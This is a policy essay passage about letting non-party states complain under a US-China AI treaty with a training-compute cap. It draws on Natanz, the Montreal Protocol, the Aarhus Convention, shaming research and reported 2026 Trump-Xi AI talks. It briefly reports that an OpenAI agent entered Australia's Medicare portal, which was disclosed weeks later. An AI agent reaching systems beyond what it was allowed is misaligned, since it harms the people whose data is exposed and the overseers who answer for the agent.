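Outsiders may notice things that the parties miss or prefer to ignore. Sweden, which was outside the Soviet bloc, raised the alarm over Chernobyl. In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and international inspectors visited it the following February. The group plainly wanted to damage the Iranian government, and some of its later allegations did not hold up, but it was right about Natanz.

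Some countries that might stay outside an AI treaty would be well placed to notice early signs of a breach. The Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. A government that licenses such exports may learn of an unusual order before the treaty's inspectors do. The average non-party would contribute much less. Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare portal only because the company told it, so it would have been very unlikely to notice a secret training run in another country.

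The other advantage is legitimacy. Most governments would bear some of the risk of an accident without having agreed to the limits meant to prevent it. A and B would also need their help, for instance to stop chip smuggling, and governments are more likely to help enforce an arrangement if they can question the states that run it. This is a good reason for A and B to answer complaints from any state, though it does not justify giving every state a right to inspect.

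### What complaints would cost

If outsiders get the treaty's main benefits anyway, they have less reason to join and accept its limits. This worries drafters most about states with AI companies of their own. The treaty could require restraint in return:

> A State that is not a Party may submit a complaint if it has declared that it observes the limit in Article 1.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is a partial precedent. Its parties restricted trade in harmful chemicals with non-parties, but could exempt a non-party that they found to be complying with the limits. If an AI treaty required non-parties to declare that they comply with its limits before they could complain, a country with no frontier developer would give up almost nothing, but a country with one would have to choose between its own large training runs and the right to complain about other countries' runs.

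Secrecy is a harder problem, because inspectors checking whether a run exceeded the cap may need hardware records and training code, which could also show a rival how to build the model. The treaty can limit C to a short answer, such as whether the inspectors found a breach and what A has done about it. C would then have to trust the inspectors, just as most parties would. A complaint can also expose C's own secrets, because A will try to work out how C knew. C may therefore stay silent to protect a source.

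Some complaints will be politically motivated. A rival could use them to delay A's developers, and B could ask a friendly outsider to make an accusation it did not want to make itself. Evidence offered for political reasons can still be true, as Natanz showed, but each complaint takes up time and may damage a reputation. An independent panel could reject weak complaints early, and the treaty could make a state pay for an inspection it requested in bad faith.

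The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that too few complaints are at least as likely a problem as too many. No party is known to have used its right to a challenge inspection since the Convention entered into force in 1997, although several have accused others of violations. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing is embarrassed, and it may face a similar demand in return. Non-parties with weaker intelligence services would probably be even more cautious.

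Letting non-parties complain risks driving parties out of a treaty. In 2021 Belarus closed Ecohome, a campaign group that had opposed a nuclear power station there and whose members had been harassed. The parties to the Aarhus Convention suspended Belarus's special rights and privileges from February 2022, and Belarus left the Convention that October. An environmental treaty arguably loses little when a government like that leaves, but an AI treaty would lose nearly everything if either of the two leading AI powers left.

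Less isolated parties have sometimes changed their rules instead. In 2017 the Aarhus committee found that the EU gave campaign groups too little access to its courts. The EU resisted, and the parties postponed a decision on the finding that year. In 2021 the EU amended its regulation, and the parties then endorsed the finding, thirteen years after the original complaint in 2008.

### Does outside pressure work?

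Most of the research concerns human rights. Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) is a statistical study of 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She measured how often the UN human rights commission, Amnesty International and the Western news media publicly criticised each government, and compared this with how the government later behaved. Criticised governments often improved political rights, for example by holding elections, but they seldom reduced killings, torture and disappearances, and sometimes committed more of them.

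She suggests that some governments lack the control over local police and soldiers to stop the violence quickly, while others use violence to offset the effects of their own reforms. The method has a weakness, because critics concentrate on governments that are already behaving badly and may be about to behave worse. Statistical controls reduce this problem but cannot remove it.

Amanda Murdie and David Davis were more optimistic in *Shaming and Blaming* (2012). Using data on more than 400 human rights organisations, they found that criticism by these organisations tended to help when campaigners were also active inside the country or when other governments and bodies joined in. A complaint from C alone would have neither kind of support, which is a reason to let several outsiders file together and to let groups inside A take part.

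Who complains also matters. *The Relational Politics of Shaming* (2018), by Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten, found that states in the UN's Universal Periodic Review were gentler with their strategic partners but more willing to accept recommendations from partners than from other states. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), Terman builds on this to explain backlash. A government can dismiss a rival's criticism as hostile and may gain support at home by defying it. Criticism from friends is harder to dismiss, but it is rarer because friends have more to lose by making it.

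If Terman is right, the rivals most eager to use a complaint clause against a state would be the least likely to persuade it. This is a reason to have a secretariat or expert committee raise complaints, since it could present a rival's evidence in its own name. The protection is limited, because the accused state could still say the committee works for its enemies.

Climate policy is probably a closer comparison. The Paris Agreement has no penalties and relies on social pressure. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz ran survey experiments about it on American adults, and reported in a 2022 article on naming and shaming that foreign criticism increased support for complying. Criticism worked best when the United States had partly complied, and less well when the government had done nothing or had a good answer to it. Criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from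 other countries, which fits poorly with Terman's findings. The experiments measured opinions about a hypothetical dispute, and a government may ignore public opinion even when criticism changes it.

The broadest study of treaties' effects, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022), reviewed 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. In the other fields, including security and human rights, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to improve results. A clause that lets a non-party complain but attaches no consequence to a breach probably would not count as an enforcement mechanism. Still, the treaties that worked seemed to work more through socialisation and shared norms than through slow legal processes, so pressure from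 other governments may matter even where it is hard to measure.

### From human rights to AI

These findings apply only partly to AI treaties. A government that tortures its opponents may believe that it needs to do so to survive, and foreign criticism will not easily change its mind. A government may likewise believe that its survival depends on AI if it thinks that the leading country will dominate the others. C's complaint would then achieve little, even under a good clause. But if a company's carelessness caused the breach, A might welcome a reason to intervene.

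Complaints about AI should also seem less like meddling than complaints about human rights, because a dangerous model in A could harm people in C. The cap is easier to judge than most human rights standards, because a training run of 3 × 10^27 plainly exceeds a cap of 10^27. But breaches may be harder to discover, because only the developer and perhaps its chip supplier may know the size of a training run, whereas a prisoner's family can often tell reporters about torture.

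Hafner-Burton's finding about uneven improvement probably holds for AI. If complaints focus on computing power, A can keep its developers below the cap while they make their models more capable by other means. Finke points out that better training data and algorithms would keep AI advancing under such a limit. An outsider could win every complaint about the cap and be no safer, so the right to complain should also cover serious incidents.

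The largest difference is time. Human rights pressure often takes years, and the successful complaint against the EU took thirteen years. A developer can finish a training run in months and copy the model in much less time. A complaint that arrives afterwards cannot undo the run, although it may lead A to secure the model or supervise the next run. The procedure therefore needs short deadlines and a power to ask for a pause, but the parties would find these features the hardest to accept from an outsider.

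### The United States, China and everyone else

An agreement between the United States and China would be the hardest test, because it could bind the two countries that matter most and leave out nearly all the others. The two countries have not concluded one yet. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed at the White House in September 2026 to a dialogue on AI that would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. Neither quoted passage limits what developers may do or mentions other states.

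The next meeting, between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, added little that an outsider could rely on. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He later said the two leaders had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. China's state news agency reported a more general appeal by Xi to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts.

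According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement on military decisions. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reported that Trump said at least minimal safeguards would be a good thing, but when a reporter asked what that meant, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Even Washington and Beijing would find it hard to hold each other to a spoken understanding without agreed terms.

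If the two governments do write a treaty, they will almost certainly refuse to let some 190 others request inspections. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and China has long resisted outside supervision of its internal affairs. An independent committee open to the public would probably fail for the same reasons. Observers would be easier to accept, but the dialogue is private, and its value may depend on that privacy.

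A duty to warn affected states has the best chance of being accepted. The two governments could exchange full incident reports privately and send any country in danger a shorter warning that describes the threat and the available precautions without admitting fault. This would ease much of the worry that they would tell each other less if outsiders could see what they shared. Both have already accepted a similar duty for nuclear accidents under the 1986 convention. That convention lets each state decide whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, and an AI clause would probably need a similar exception for military systems.

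The warning would be valuable. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach at least four weeks after recording it internally. A 72-hour rule would have shortened that delay only if the US government had known about the incident, so the treaty would also have to require each party to make its developers report incidents promptly.

Some outsiders can bargain for such a clause. The United States and China could not control the supply of advanced chips for long without the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and those governments could ask for incident warnings in return for their help. Poorer countries have nothing comparable to offer, so they would depend on the chip-making countries to ask for warnings for every affected state, not only themselves.
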